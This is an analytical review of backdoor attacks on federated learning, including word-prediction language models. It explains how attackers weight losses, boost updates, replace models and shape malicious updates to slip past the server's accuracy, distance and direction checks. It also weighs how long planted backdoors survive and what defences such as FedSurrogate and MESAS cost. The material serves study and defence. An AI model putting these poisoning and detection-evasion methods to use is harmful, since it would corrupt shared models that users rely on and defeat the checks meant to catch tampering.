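*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) notes that the two losses unavoidably conflict on inputs with the backdoor feature, because they require different answers. If such inputs are common, no model can do well on both losses, so the attacker has to choose a rare feature. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues tested a common one, with an attacker who tried to make a handwritten-digit classifier read every 4 as a 7. About a tenth of all inputs are 4s, so the researchers had to report accuracy without the 4s separately.

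The goals can also interfere on other inputs, because they share parameters. *I2I Backdoor* (2024), which attacks models that turn one image into another, reports that the gradients of the main task and the backdoor commonly conflict to some degree. The attack computes the cosine similarity of the two gradients for every batch. When it is negative, the attack uses an existing method, PCGrad, to remove the opposing part of a gradient. The 2024 models were trained centrally, so no averaging diluted the result.

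An attacker who controls its own training can try several values of λ and keep the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider an attacker who cannot do this because it works through malicious code hidden in a software library and never sees the data or the resulting model. The code has to set the weights itself during training, so it chooses two weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. In the example above, these are about 0.41 for the ordinary loss and 0.59 for the adversarial loss, which corresponds to λ = 1.4. With these weights, a small step reduces both losses by the same amount.

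They also argue that fixed weights may not give the best balance even when the attacker can choose them. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes other ways to adjust the weights during training, such as by how fast each loss is falling. A malicious client could use any of these methods on its own device, but they would balance the two goals only in its local model. The server then averages that model's update with updates from clients that train only on the ordinary loss.

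### Mixing examples in one batch

Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image attack has no separate weight for the adversarial loss. The attacker trains on the average loss over a batch, so the 20 backdoor images among the 64 set the balance through their number. If L_ord and L_adv are now the average losses on the two kinds of image, the loss on a batch is

(44 × L_ord + 20 × L_adv) / 64

Apart from an overall factor, this is L_ord + 0.45 × L_adv, so the mixture corresponds to λ = 0.45. The pixel-pattern backdoor used 5 images per batch, which corresponds to about 0.08. To get λ = 10 this way, an attacker would have to fill about 58 of the 64 places with backdoor images, leaving only six ordinary ones to preserve accuracy. A weight in the loss can raise λ without displacing ordinary images.

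Mixing also means reusing the few images that have the backdoor feature. An attacker with 640 ordinary images has ten batches per pass, with 200 places in total for 27 images of green cars, so each image appears about seven times. Bagdasaryan and colleagues added random noise to the 27 images to help the model recognise new images of green cars.

The weight α in their paper's objective balances the loss on all of the attacker's examples against a penalty for looking unusual, rather than balancing the backdoor against the ordinary task.

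Herath and colleagues use a more complex combination. Their attacker adds sunglasses to photographs of faces and trains the model to answer "black hair" for the edited copies. For each pair, the loss is the average of the cross-entropy for the true hair colour on the original and for "black" on the edited copy. The attacker also adds the losses on further original and edited photographs, a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two versions apart, and a penalty for moving far from the global model.

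Under plain averaging, the additional terms made little difference. Simple mixing succeeded on 77 per cent of test photographs with one network and 92 per cent with another, compared with 81 and 92 per cent for the full objective. The 4-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs and rounds. Two of the eight clients were malicious and neither boosted its update, so these results show how well the objectives work when a quarter of the clients are malicious, not when only one is.

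### Weighting the loss and boosting the update

Three operations are easy to confuse: weighting the adversarial loss, multiplying only the malicious part of an update, and multiplying the whole update. This is partly because Bhagoji and colleagues use λ for both a weight in the loss and a boost factor. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) distinguishes boosting the malicious updates from replacing the whole model, but weighting the loss should also be distinguished from both.

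In the two-parameter example, suppose ten clients each have an effective weight of 0.1 and take a single training step. The nine honest clients each send the update u = (0.4, 0). Without an attack, the global model would move by (0.4, 0).

| What the attacker does | Attacker sends | Global model moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on both losses equally, no boost | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.39, 0.03) |
| Sets λ = 10 in the loss, no boost | (−0.6, 3) | (0.30, 0.30) |
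| Multiplies only the malicious part by 10 | (−0.6, 3) | (0.30, 0.30) |
| Trains on both losses equally, multiplies the whole update by 10 | (3, 3) | (0.66, 0.30) |
| Sets λ = 10 and multiplies the whole update by 10 | (−6, 30) | (−0.24, 3) |

Without weighting or a boost, the global model's second parameter hardly changes and the adversarial loss rises, because averaging dilutes the attacker's update. The same dilution makes ordinary data poisoning ineffective.

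With λ = 10, the attacker's own update would make its local model worse at the ordinary task. But the server's averaging divides the malicious part by ten, while the ordinary steps from all ten clients combine to give u. The global model therefore moves by u + v, as if every client had trained with λ = 1. For a single step, the weight of the attacker's goal relative to the ordinary loss in the global model is aλ, so the attacker can use a much larger λ than you would guess from its local model's accuracy.

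Multiplying the whole update also applies the malicious part at full strength, but it adds an extra ordinary training step, so the first parameter moves by 0.66 instead of 0.4. Combining both methods moves the second parameter ten times too far and the first in the wrong direction.

Weighting the loss and multiplying the malicious part of the update have the same effect here only because the clients take one plain gradient step. Over many steps, the effects differ. As the local model becomes confident in the wrong answer, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks towards zero, so multiplying it by ten adds little. A larger λ gets the local model to the wrong answer sooner, but it does not make the finished update ten times as long. The server still reduces that update to a tenth, so an attacker who trains until the model is confident in the wrong answer has to boost the update after training,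 whatever λ it used.

Joint training produces a single update that does not show which part came from which loss, so an attacker who wants to boost only the malicious part after training has to train for the two goals separately. In Bhagoji and colleagues' alternating variant, the attacker trains on the adversarial loss, multiplies the resulting change, and then trains on the ordinary loss from there.

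### The dispute over what to boost

The two groups commented on each other's methods. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote in their technical report that boosting the whole update is ineffective before the model has converged. In the introduction to their 2019 conference paper, they distinguish the methods by timing, saying that the other group replaces the model at convergence, while their own goal is to cause a wrong answer even when the model is far from convergence.

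Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that boosting the malicious part amounts to raising the learning rate on the backdoor examples. They argued that this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it has learned when it trains on something else. The attacker would then have to take part in every round to keep the backdoor in place, so they recommended lowering the attacker's learning rate instead. They also objected that the other attack changes the answer for only one picture and does not converge for large networks.

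Neither group's experiments settle the question. In Bhagoji and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker took part in every round from the start of training. The results show that one client can force a wrong answer on a model that has barely begun to learn, but not how long that answer would last after the attacker left. In a further experiment with 100 clients, ten of them selected at random each round, the wrong answer was missing in some rounds when only honest clients had taken part, though it was present at the end of training. This is some evidence for the predicted forgetting, but it does not show that boosting only the malicious part was the cause, because the experiment had no comparison with a boosted whole update.

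Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their attack before convergence by planting one backdoor sentence at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors planted in the very early rounds faded quickly, while those planted late in training tended to last. With 99 honest clients per round and a server learning rate of 800, the honest clients contributed about 95 per cent of their average update. This is close to the 90 per cent in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, so the honest contribution was not artificially small. Whole-update boosting can therefore plant a backdoor early, but the honest clients soon overwrite it. If "ineffective" means that the backdoor does not last, the two groups partly agree.

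The argument about learning rates applies better to weighting the loss than to boosting a finished update. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the loss on some examples by ten has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate for those examples by ten. In explicit boosting, however, the attacker trains at its usual rate and multiplies the finished update, and the server's averaging then cancels the multiplication. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also multiply their update by 100 to offset the averaging. The faster forgetting, if it is real, may have more to do with attacking an untrained model and training on a single picture.

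Newer work has mostly kept the whole-update version, which García-Márquez and colleagues also use as a test attack. *CARVY-FL* (2026), a proposed defence based on voting, treats a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat because the attack does little harm to ordinary performance. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) still describes model replacement as an attack to use when the model is near convergence, but as less realistic than sending poisoned updates over several rounds.

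To compare the two methods directly, one could plant the same backdoor in the same partly trained model, once by boosting only the malicious part of the update and once by boosting the whole update. Only honest clients would then continue the training.

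## Making the malicious update resemble honest ones

A server that receives updates separately can test each one before adding it to the average. Standard federated learning includes no such test, and secure aggregation makes one impossible. To make the attacker's task harder, Bhagoji and colleagues assumed a server that checks accuracy and distance. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also considered a server that compares directions. Both groups built the checks into the attacker's training objective.

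### Checking accuracy and distance

To check accuracy, the server adds a single update to G at full strength and tests the resulting model on labelled examples held out for testing. It rejects the update if this model's accuracy is more than a chosen tolerance below that of a model built from all the other updates. Because honest clients' accuracy also varies, a tolerance tight enough to catch more malicious updates also rejects some honest ones.

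A plainly boosted update tends to fail the server's check because the attacker sized it for averaging. In the ten-client example, the attacker sends (3, −4) to move the model by (0.3, −0.4), but the server tests a model moved by the full (3, −4). Bhagoji and colleagues' basic attack, which trained only on the mislabelled picture, never passed this check at a tolerance of 10 percentage points.

To check distance, the server computes the L2 distance between one client's update and each of the others, and notes the smallest and largest. It then compares these with the distances among the other clients. The client's score is the larger of two gaps:

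- its largest distance compared with the smallest distance between any two other clients
- its smallest distance compared with the largest distance between any two other clients

The server flags the client if the score exceeds a tolerance, which may change from round to round. In the ten-client example, any two honest updates are between 0.01 and 0.12 apart, so an honest client compared with the other honest clients scores at most 0.1. The boosted update (3, −4) is about 5 away from every honest update and scores about 5.

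In practice, boosted updates are not always unusually long. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the basic attack's update was much sparser than an honest one, and its entries covered a smaller range. The attacker took five training steps on one picture, while each honest client went through 6,000 pictures five times, and multiplying the attacker's update by ten did not make up the difference. The update still stood out because its distances from the honest updates shrank over the rounds, while the distances among honest updates stayed roughly constant. This was probably because the attacker had less and less to change once the global model had learned the wrong answer.

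### Checking direction

Comparing the directions of the updates does not expose boosting, and it may not expose the backdoor either. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were almost at right angles to each other, with very little variation in the angles, so a malicious update pointing in its own direction did not look unusual.

They considered it more effective to compare each submitted model with the previous global model. This cosine similarity does depend on the boost, because the submitted model is G plus the update. If the update is at right angles to G, the similarity is

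length of G / √((length of G)² + (length of update)²)

Suppose G has length 10, an honest update has length 1, and all updates are perpendicular to G. The honest client's model then has a similarity of 0.995 to G. If the attacker's update has length 0.1 before boosting, the attacker's model has a similarity of 0.99995, but multiplying the update by 100 lowers this to 0.71.

The paper describes a boosted model as having greater similarity than honest ones. This is probably a slip, because the attack it then proposes trains the model to raise the similarity.

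### A penalty for distance

Bhagoji and colleagues' combined objective adds a third term to the adversarial loss and the ordinary loss:

L = λ × L_adv + L_ord + ρ × ‖δ − r‖

Here δ is the attacker's update, r is the average honest update from the previous round, and the double bars denote length. The attacker uses the previous round's average because it cannot see the current honest updates.

The ordinary loss helps with the accuracy check but does not ensure a small distance, because a neural network can reach a similar loss with many different parameter values. The third term favours values close to those the honest clients are moving towards.

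The experiments used λ = 10 and ρ = 0.0001, so the distance term carried little weight. Moving the update one unit closer to r lowers the objective by 0.0001. Raising the probability of the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by about 0.2, as much as moving 2,000 units closer. The term therefore matters mainly for parameters that the other two losses leave largely undetermined, and a large network may have many of these.

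With this objective, the malicious update was about as far from the honest updates as they were from each other, and the distribution of its entries looked similar to an honest client's. But it passed the accuracy check in only 10 of 15 rounds, so the server would have rejected it in the other five.

### Alternating between the two goals

To pass more often, Bhagoji and colleagues separated the goals in a scheme called alternating minimisation. The attacker starts from G and repeats three operations:

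1. It takes a training step on the adversarial loss alone.
2. It multiplies the resulting change by the boost factor and adds it to the model.
3. It takes further steps on the ordinary loss and the distance term, starting from the boosted model.

In the experiment, the attacker repeated this cycle ten times per round, taking ten steps on the ordinary loss and distance term for every adversarial step. The extra steps repair the damage done by the boosted change. Because the attacker applies the boost during training, it does not multiply the finished update again.

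In the two-parameter example from the discussion of loss weights, an honest update is (0.4, 0) and the adversarial step is (−0.1, 0.3). Multiplying that step by ten gives (−1, 3), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction for the ordinary task. Suppose that repairing the update by training on the ordinary loss then brings the first parameter to 0.4, the same value as in an honest update, and leaves the second alone. The attacker sends (0.4, 3), and the global model moves by (0.4, 0.3), which is all of the ordinary progress plus the attacker's full step in the second parameter.

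The attacker's update still differs from an honest one by 3 in the second parameter. The distance term can reduce this difference, but whatever the value of ρ, each unit it removes also reduces the global model's movement towards the wrong answer by 0.1.

In a large network, a malicious update can be hard to distinguish from honest ones, because honest updates already differ from each other in many other parameters. If honest updates have length 10 and are at right angles to each other, any two are 14.1 apart. If an attacker takes a similar update and adds a malicious part of length 3, at right angles to the rest, the result is 14.5 away from each honest update.

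On Fashion-MNIST, the alternating scheme produced malicious models with accuracy close to the global model's. The range of distances between malicious and honest updates followed the range among honest updates throughout training and overlapped with it. Bhagoji and colleagues found that the scheme without the distance term made the distribution of the update's entries somewhat more like an honest client's, but the match was closest with the term included.

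The wrong answer took hold more slowly. The table shows the global model's confidence in it.

| Round | Basic boosted attack | Alternating minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The paper says the alternating attack succeeds with high confidence from round 2, but its figures contradict this. The delay is only about two rounds, which matters little to an attacker who takes part in every round but much more to one the server seldom selects.

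The scheme also reduced the damage to ordinary accuracy. On the census data, the global model stayed 84 per cent accurate, compared with about 80 per cent under the basic attack, although its confidence in the wrong answer was only about 0.7. The global model again converged with ten target pictures instead of one.

The attacker needs enough ordinary data for the repair steps. When Bhagoji and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST among 100 clients, each client had about 600 images. The alternating scheme still caused the intended misclassification and made the malicious model more accurate, but the shortage of data limited the gain in accuracy.

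In these experiments, identically distributed data made the server's checks easier but also helped the attacker. The attacker's pictures came from the same distribution as the server's held-out data, so a low ordinary loss on the attacker's device predicted good accuracy in the server's test. If the data were uneven across clients, this prediction would be less reliable, but honest clients would also fail the test more often.

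### Constrain-and-scale

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a more general objective, in which the penalty can represent whatever the server measures:

L = α × L_class + (1 − α) × L_ano

L_class is the classification loss on batches that mix ordinary and backdoor examples, so it covers both tasks. L_ano is the anomaly penalty, which might be the distance from the global model or, for the direction check above, 1 minus the cosine similarity to the global model. With α = 1, the attacker ignores the check. Lowering α puts more weight on the anomaly penalty and less on the classification loss.

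The attacker trains on this objective and then multiplies the finished update by the boost factor, which is why the method is called constrain-and-scale. In alternating minimisation, the repair steps come after the boost instead.

Boosting removes part of the resemblance because it makes the malicious update longer. In the cosine example, an attacker who boosts by 100 would have to start with an update of length 0.01 to match an honest update of length 1. The attacker therefore has to find a backdoor very close to the global model G or accept a smaller boost, and either can make the backdoor less accurate.

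Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this trade-off for the sentence "pasta from Astoria is delicious", varying α and the boost factor. Constrain-and-scale gave higher backdoor accuracy than training without the penalty and then scaling, and it kept a high cosine similarity to the previous global model. If the server checks only the length of an update, they recommend the simpler method of training without the penalty and scaling up to the permitted length.

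How much backdoor accuracy the attacker loses by staying close to the global model depends on the backdoor. In a test with five malicious clients among the 100 in a round, the backdoored model for some sentences was almost the same as the global model. For other sentences, the backdoored model could not stay close and still reach 100 per cent backdoor accuracy, because averaging with the honest models destroyed the backdoor.

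### What happens when the check is not the expected one

Both groups gave the attacker an objective that matched the server's check. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state this as an assumption and justify it by Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the adversary knows how it works. That is a reasonable standard for a defence, but the results show how well an attacker does against a check it has prepared for and give little evidence of how it would do against a different one.

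Later tests have been less favourable to the attacker. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) trained malicious models on a weighted sum of the backdoor loss and the distance from the global model. The defences Multi-Krum and FLARE detected these models even when the backdoor loss had a weight of 0.001 and the distance 0.999. The paper concludes that an attacker should change selected layers instead of constraining all of them.

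*SoK* retested both 2018 attacks in 2025 against 17 defences. The table averages the results over the defences, two training algorithms, and even and uneven data splits. The last row shows an attack that only poisons the training data with a visible trigger, without boosting or a penalty.

| Attack | MNIST digits: attack success | MNIST digits: ordinary accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: ordinary accuracy |
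|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95% | – | 71% |
| Alternating minimisation | 43% | 89% | 5% | 58% |
| Model replacement with anomaly penalty | 58% | 70% | 57% | 63% |
| Poisoned data only | 73% | 94% | 74% | 70% |

On CIFAR-10, alternating minimisation damaged the model but rarely produced the behaviour the attacker wanted. Uneven data does not fully explain this, since the attack's success rate was below 1 per cent even when all clients' data had the same distribution. *SoK* attributes the poor results of the more elaborate attacks to the many settings that must be adjusted for each data set, and warns that adding too many constraints to evade detection may weaken an attack.

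Averaging strongly dilutes one client's poisoned data, so the simplest attack's success rate of more than 70 per cent suggests that several clients were malicious. The result should therefore not be applied to lone attackers. A group needs to boost its updates less than a lone attacker does, so it has less to hide.

A server can also use several checks at once. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, point out that a single weight α works for one penalty, or for several of similar size. If the classification loss is 10 and two penalties are 1 and 0.0001, training will hardly reduce the second penalty. They tested a stronger attacker who first rescales the penalties to the size of the largest loss, and report that this attacker circumvented nine existing defences.

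Krauß and Dmitrienko's defence, MESAS, checks six metrics chosen so that improving one tends to worsen another. An attacker then has to choose between an effective backdoor and an inconspicuous update, a conflict known as the adversarial dilemma. They report that MESAS consistently detected the stronger attacker in tests with nine backdoors and three data sets.

*Defending the Edge* (2025) claims more broadly that no backdoor can stay effective if its update is about as long as an honest one and also passes a check on the variance of the model's internal representations. The claim rests on patterns observed across several attacks, so a new attack could refute it. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) proposed scoring each update on 28 features, which doesn't require the server to have its own clean data. Each added feature is another constraint for the attacker, but it can also make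 honest updates look unusual.

### Honest clients that fail the checks

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested how honest clients would do under an accuracy check. They trained their CIFAR-10 model for 100 more rounds from round 10,000, when it had 91 per cent accuracy. They considered this the most favourable time for the check, because local models become more similar to the global model as training converges. Even so, 28 of the 100 clients submitted a model at least once with only 10 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

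These clients were honest, but their data contained far more of some classes than of others, and they trained at a high learning rate, so their models lost the ability to recognise the less common classes. Averaging with other clients' models corrected this. When the researchers made the data more uneven, more clients submitted models with this problem.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that excluding all these contributions would have produced a poor global model. The count of 28 clients alone does not establish this. The server selected ten clients per round and received 1,000 submissions in total, and none of the 28 failed every time. Rejecting only the failed submissions might harm the model much less than banning every client that failed once, which would remove more than a quarter of the participants.

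Checks on the length and direction of updates have the same difficulty. *Coward* found a clear association between the length of clients' updates and detectors' mistakes in identifying malicious clients. Some honest clients had large, very one-sided data sets, which made the malicious client look ordinary by comparison.

*FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors for several recent defences. The federation had 20 clients with uneven data, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. The table shows averages over three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. FLAME, Snowball and AlignIns are earlier defences, and FedSurrogate is the paper's own.

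| Defence | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | 90% | 82% |
| FLAME | 100% | 32% | 83% | 2% |
| Snowball (shortened version) | 100% | 88% | 55% | 5% |
| AlignIns | 33% | 41% | 88% | 61% |
| FedSurrogate | 99% | 8% | 88% | 2% |

Snowball stopped most of the backdoors, but it did so by rejecting almost every client. FLAME was about as effective as FedSurrogate against the attacks but flagged about five of the 16 honest clients. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy was 57 per cent under FLAME, compared with 70 per cent under plain averaging. Such a defence is likely to exclude the clients with the most unusual data, so accuracy may fall by more than the average for the people those clients represent.

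If only one client in 100 were malicious and these error rates stayed the same, FedSurrogate would flag about eight honest clients along with the attacker. It limits the harm from such false positives by replacing only the most suspicious layers of a flagged update with those of a similar trusted client, and by giving the result less weight.

It also averages each client's score over the rounds, so a client whose data looked odd once can recover. This would help the 28 clients in the earlier experiment, who failed only some of the time. But the averaging depends on clients returning often under an identity the server recognises. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, the server selected 100 of 83,293 participants per round, so a client would wait about 830 rounds on average between turns. The server would have no history to compare for an attacker selected only once.

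## How often a lone attacker is selected and how long its effect lasts

An attacker who controls one client can act only in rounds for which the server selects that client. If the server picks m of K clients at random each round, the client's chance of selection is m/K per round and the average wait is K/m rounds. In the Reddit experiment, with 100 of 83,293 clients selected per round, the average wait is 833 rounds. Individual waits vary widely, with half shorter than about 580 rounds and 37 per cent longer than 833.

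Production systems can be much larger. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives a practical range of a thousand to ten billion clients for cross-device learning. In a federation of ten million phones, an attacker would be selected on average once in 10,000 rounds if the server chose 1,000 phones per round, and once in 100,000 rounds if it chose 100. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that common image and word-prediction tasks converge in fewer than 10,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the attacker would have a 37 per cent chance of never being selected with 1,000 phones per round, and a 90 per cent chance with 100.

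In a consortium of ten hospitals where all ten take part in every round, a malicious hospital can renew its backdoor each round, before the others' training removes it.

### Combining the wait with the backdoor's lifetime

Suppose a backdoor works for D rounds after each of the attacker's turns. The global model then contains it whenever the server has selected the attacker at least once in the last D rounds, which has probability

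1 − (1 − m/K)^D

The table compares a backdoor that lasts 20 rounds with one that lasts 1,000. It assumes that the attacker needs only one round to plant the backdoor, as in the single-round experiments of 2018.

| Federation | Average wait | Rounds with a working backdoor, if it lasts 20 rounds | If it lasts 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten institutions, all selected | 1 round | 100% | 100% |
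| 10 of 100 clients | 10 rounds | 88% | almost 100% |
| 100 of 83,293 clients | 833 rounds | 2.4% | 70% |
| 1,000 of ten million | 10,000 rounds | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| 100 of ten million | 100,000 rounds | 0.02% | 1% |

Durability makes little difference to an attacker in a small consortium, but a lone attacker among thousands of clients depends on it.

An attacker who controls several clients waits less time to be selected. In the Reddit experiment, eight malicious clients would together be selected about once in 104 rounds, yet Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that these clients achieved a mean backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. That is surprisingly high, because even a permanent backdoor would be present in only about 36 per cent of those rounds on average if the model started clean and the server selected clients at random. The malicious clients may have been selected early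 by chance, or the researchers may have counted rounds differently.

The image experiment is easier to reconcile with how often a lone attacker is selected. One malicious client in 100 would be selected about once every ten rounds, and it achieved the same high backdoor accuracy as an attacker who poisoned the data of 20 clients.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that participants keep updating the model after it converges and while it is in use, so the attacker has opportunities until the model is retired. They count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for at least one round. Success in one round is enough to show that a vulnerability exists, but users may never receive that round's model. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, a phone in a production system makes predictions with a different model from the one it is training. A backdoor that comes and goes between rounds would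 reach users only if it was present in a released version.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest clients can remove a backdoor without knowing that it exists. If their data include correctly labelled inputs like the attacker's, their training directly corrects the wrong answer. Even without such inputs, they keep changing parameters that the backdoor shares with the ordinary task. Keeping the wrong answer does not lower their loss, so these changes can gradually undo the backdoor.

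Suppose the attacker's word starts with a score 5 points above the next most likely word's. If honest training reduces this lead by 0.05 points per round, the model keeps predicting the attacker's word for 100 rounds. If it reduces the lead by 0.25 points per round, the effect lasts only 20 rounds.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues compare this to catastrophic forgetting in a network that learns two tasks. The global model is trained on its main task every round but on the backdoor only when the attacker is selected. They tried elastic weight consolidation, which counters forgetting by penalising changes to parameters important for an earlier task, but it did not improve their results. The choice of backdoor, the timing and the attacker's learning rate mattered more.

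Backdoors last longer on rare inputs because honest clients seldom train on them. In the word predictor, the embeddings of an unusual trigger sentence can stay almost unchanged for a long time. Backdoors with a common trigger sentence or an uncommon final word faded faster. One of these, which taught the model to complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked for more than 20 rounds.

Among the image backdoors, the striped wall did better than the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect this is because green cars are more like the images honest clients already have. That is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

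The attacker therefore has to choose between affecting many users and making the backdoor last. If many people type the trigger, training on their phones would remove the backdoor from the model.

Late rounds help because the honest contribution, H, is smaller by then and overwrites less of the backdoor.

The attacker's low learning rate probably helps the backdoor last because it keeps the backdoored model close to G, where the ordinary loss is still low and honest clients have little to correct. A larger change would probably raise the ordinary loss, and honest training would then push the model back toward G, possibly removing the backdoor.

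### Durability in the 2018 experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious" at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. It tended to last if they planted it after round 1,000.

This helps an attacker who cannot choose when to act, because 90 per cent of the rounds came after that point. At the Reddit selection rate, a lone attacker could expect to be selected about eleven times in those 9,000 rounds. However, the test covered only one sentence, with a rare trigger and a fairly common final word, and the paper's other results suggest that this kind of backdoor lasts unusually long.

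The accuracy of the image backdoors, by contrast, jumped in the round of the attack, dropped soon afterwards and then rose again, although the attacker was not selected again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the attacker's low learning rate. Training at a low rate produces a backdoored model very close to G, but most nearby models lack the backdoor. Honest clients train at a higher rate and move the global model away from the backdoored one. The attack has still shifted the global model in the direction of the backdoor, so further training is likely to lead to another model that contains it.

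A higher learning rate would prevent the initial drop but could also make the update look abnormal to the server. The word predictor showed no such drop, presumably because honest clients rarely changed the embeddings involved.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested random selection with ten of 100 clients chosen per round for at most 50 rounds, so the attacker could expect to be selected about five times. The planted error appeared and disappeared between rounds but was present at the end.

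The final result depends partly on luck, because the attacker had a 41 per cent chance of being selected at least once in the last five rounds, as in any other five. The attacker waited only ten rounds on average between selections, so the experiment cannot show whether the error would last through a wait of hundreds of rounds.

### Training for later rounds

The 2018 attacks were designed to produce a backdoor that works in the next global model, G_next. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) proposed an attack called Anticipate, which trains the malicious update so that the backdoor also works several rounds later. Bhagoji and colleagues had already estimated the honest clients' contribution to the current round, and Anticipate simulates future rounds as well.

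Let G_1 be the global model immediately after the attacker's turn, G_2 the model one round later, and so on up to G_k. The attacker minimises

L_adv(G_1) + L_ord(G_1) + … + L_adv(G_k) + L_ord(G_k)

All of these models depend on the update the attacker sends now. The attacker cannot compute them exactly because it does not have the other clients' data, so it uses its own clean data as a substitute:

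1. It draws random batches of its clean data to represent a few honest clients and simulates their training.
2. It averages the simulated results with its malicious model to predict G_1.
3. It simulates further rounds without a malicious client to predict G_2 to G_k.
4. It computes how a small change in the malicious model would affect the losses of all these predicted models, and adjusts the malicious model accordingly.

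The attacker repeats this with new random batches until it has finished training. The gradient in the last step passes through the simulated honest training, so it favours changes that honest clients would leave in place. Suppose honest training halves a planted change in one parameter every round but doesn't affect a planted change in another. After four rounds, a change of 1 has shrunk to 0.06 in the first parameter and is still 1 in the second. An attacker who looks only one round ahead would see a smaller difference, 0.5 against 1.

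Wen and colleagues compared Anticipate with a version of the 2018 attack that trains only for the current model. The server limited the length of every update, and both attacks scaled their updates up to that limit. Training lasted 2,000 rounds with ten clients per round, and the attacker took part in randomly chosen rounds among the first 500. The task on Reddit was again word prediction, and the task on Sentiment140 was to classify tweets as positive or negative.

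The table shows backdoor accuracy after the attacker's last turn, averaged over five runs. It also compares the number of turns in the experiment with the number one client could expect under random selection.

| Task | Turns in the experiment | Turns one client could expect | Backdoor accuracy, earlier attack | Backdoor accuracy, Anticipate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 100 | 50 | 48% | 74% |
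| CIFAR-10, even data | 100 | 50 | 59% | 81% |
| Reddit, 2,000 clients | 50 | 2.5 | 11% | 31% |
| Sentiment140, 1,000 clients | 100 | 5 | 27% | 30% |

In the one run the paper plots for CIFAR-10 with uneven data, the backdoor's accuracy was still around 65 per cent after the attack period, compared with 25 per cent for the earlier attack. The improvement on Sentiment140 was small.

Anticipating later rounds clearly helps in most of these tests, but the attacker got 2 to 20 times as many turns as a lone client would. Wen and colleagues chose the numbers of turns so that the earlier attack would have some success. In effect, the experiments show what an attacker with several clients can do when the server never selects two of them at once.

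With only 100 clean images, compared with 500 for each honest client, the attacker could still predict honest training well enough to plant a strong backdoor. Using random noise in place of other clients' data was not enough. Simulating more steps ahead was not always better, since 9 steps gave the highest accuracy at the end of training among the settings tested, which ranged from 3 to 11.

The number of clients per round restricted the attack more seriously. With more than 20 clients, the attack needed more than 100 turns to work, probably because the length limit kept the attacker from making up for its smaller share of the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that production systems can select up to 5,000 clients per round. Very uneven data also weakened the attack, although it still did better than the earlier one.

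Neurotoxin, another attack from 2022, is designed to make a backdoor last by avoiding the parameters that honest training changes most. Wen and colleagues found that it made the earlier attack last longer but planted the backdoor slowly, and that it did worse overall than Anticipate. Slow planting is a serious drawback for a lone attacker with very few turns.

### How realistic the lone attacker is

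Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated how many clients an attacker could control. Earlier work on attacks that ruin the whole model assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were malicious. To control 25 per cent of the clients of a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.01 per cent practical for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and at most 0.1 per cent for data poisoning.

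The argument is largely about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software, rent an existing network of hacked devices, or build a new one. The attacker would then need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. People with that much access could instead use it to commit bank fraud or steal passwords.

These costs are a strong reason to doubt that anyone would attack with millions of phones, but they hardly affect an attacker who needs only one. That attacker's main obstacle is having to wait to be selected.

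The paper's experiments test only untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's overall accuracy, and not backdoors or single planted errors. In the largest simulation, 34,000 clients trained a model for 500 rounds to recognise handwritten characters, with 50 clients per round and plain averaging. When 0.01 per cent of clients (three or four) were malicious, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points from 82.3 per cent, according to the results section. The introduction gives a much larger drop for the same share, from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent.

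Shejwalkar and colleagues credit random selection for this robustness, because many rounds include no malicious client. At these rates, the server would select one about once in 200 rounds. Their attack on plain averaging multiplies the malicious update by a number as large as 10^20, and they note that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one such client. But they measure the damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so a model that reached 80 per cent before that selection would still score 80 per cent afterwards.

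The measure is defensible for untargeted attacks, because an operator who noticed the collapse could go back to an earlier version of the model. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so the operator would get no such warning. The paper also acknowledges that mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, even though the same technique does almost nothing as an untargeted attack. Its reassuring results therefore provide little evidence about backdoors.

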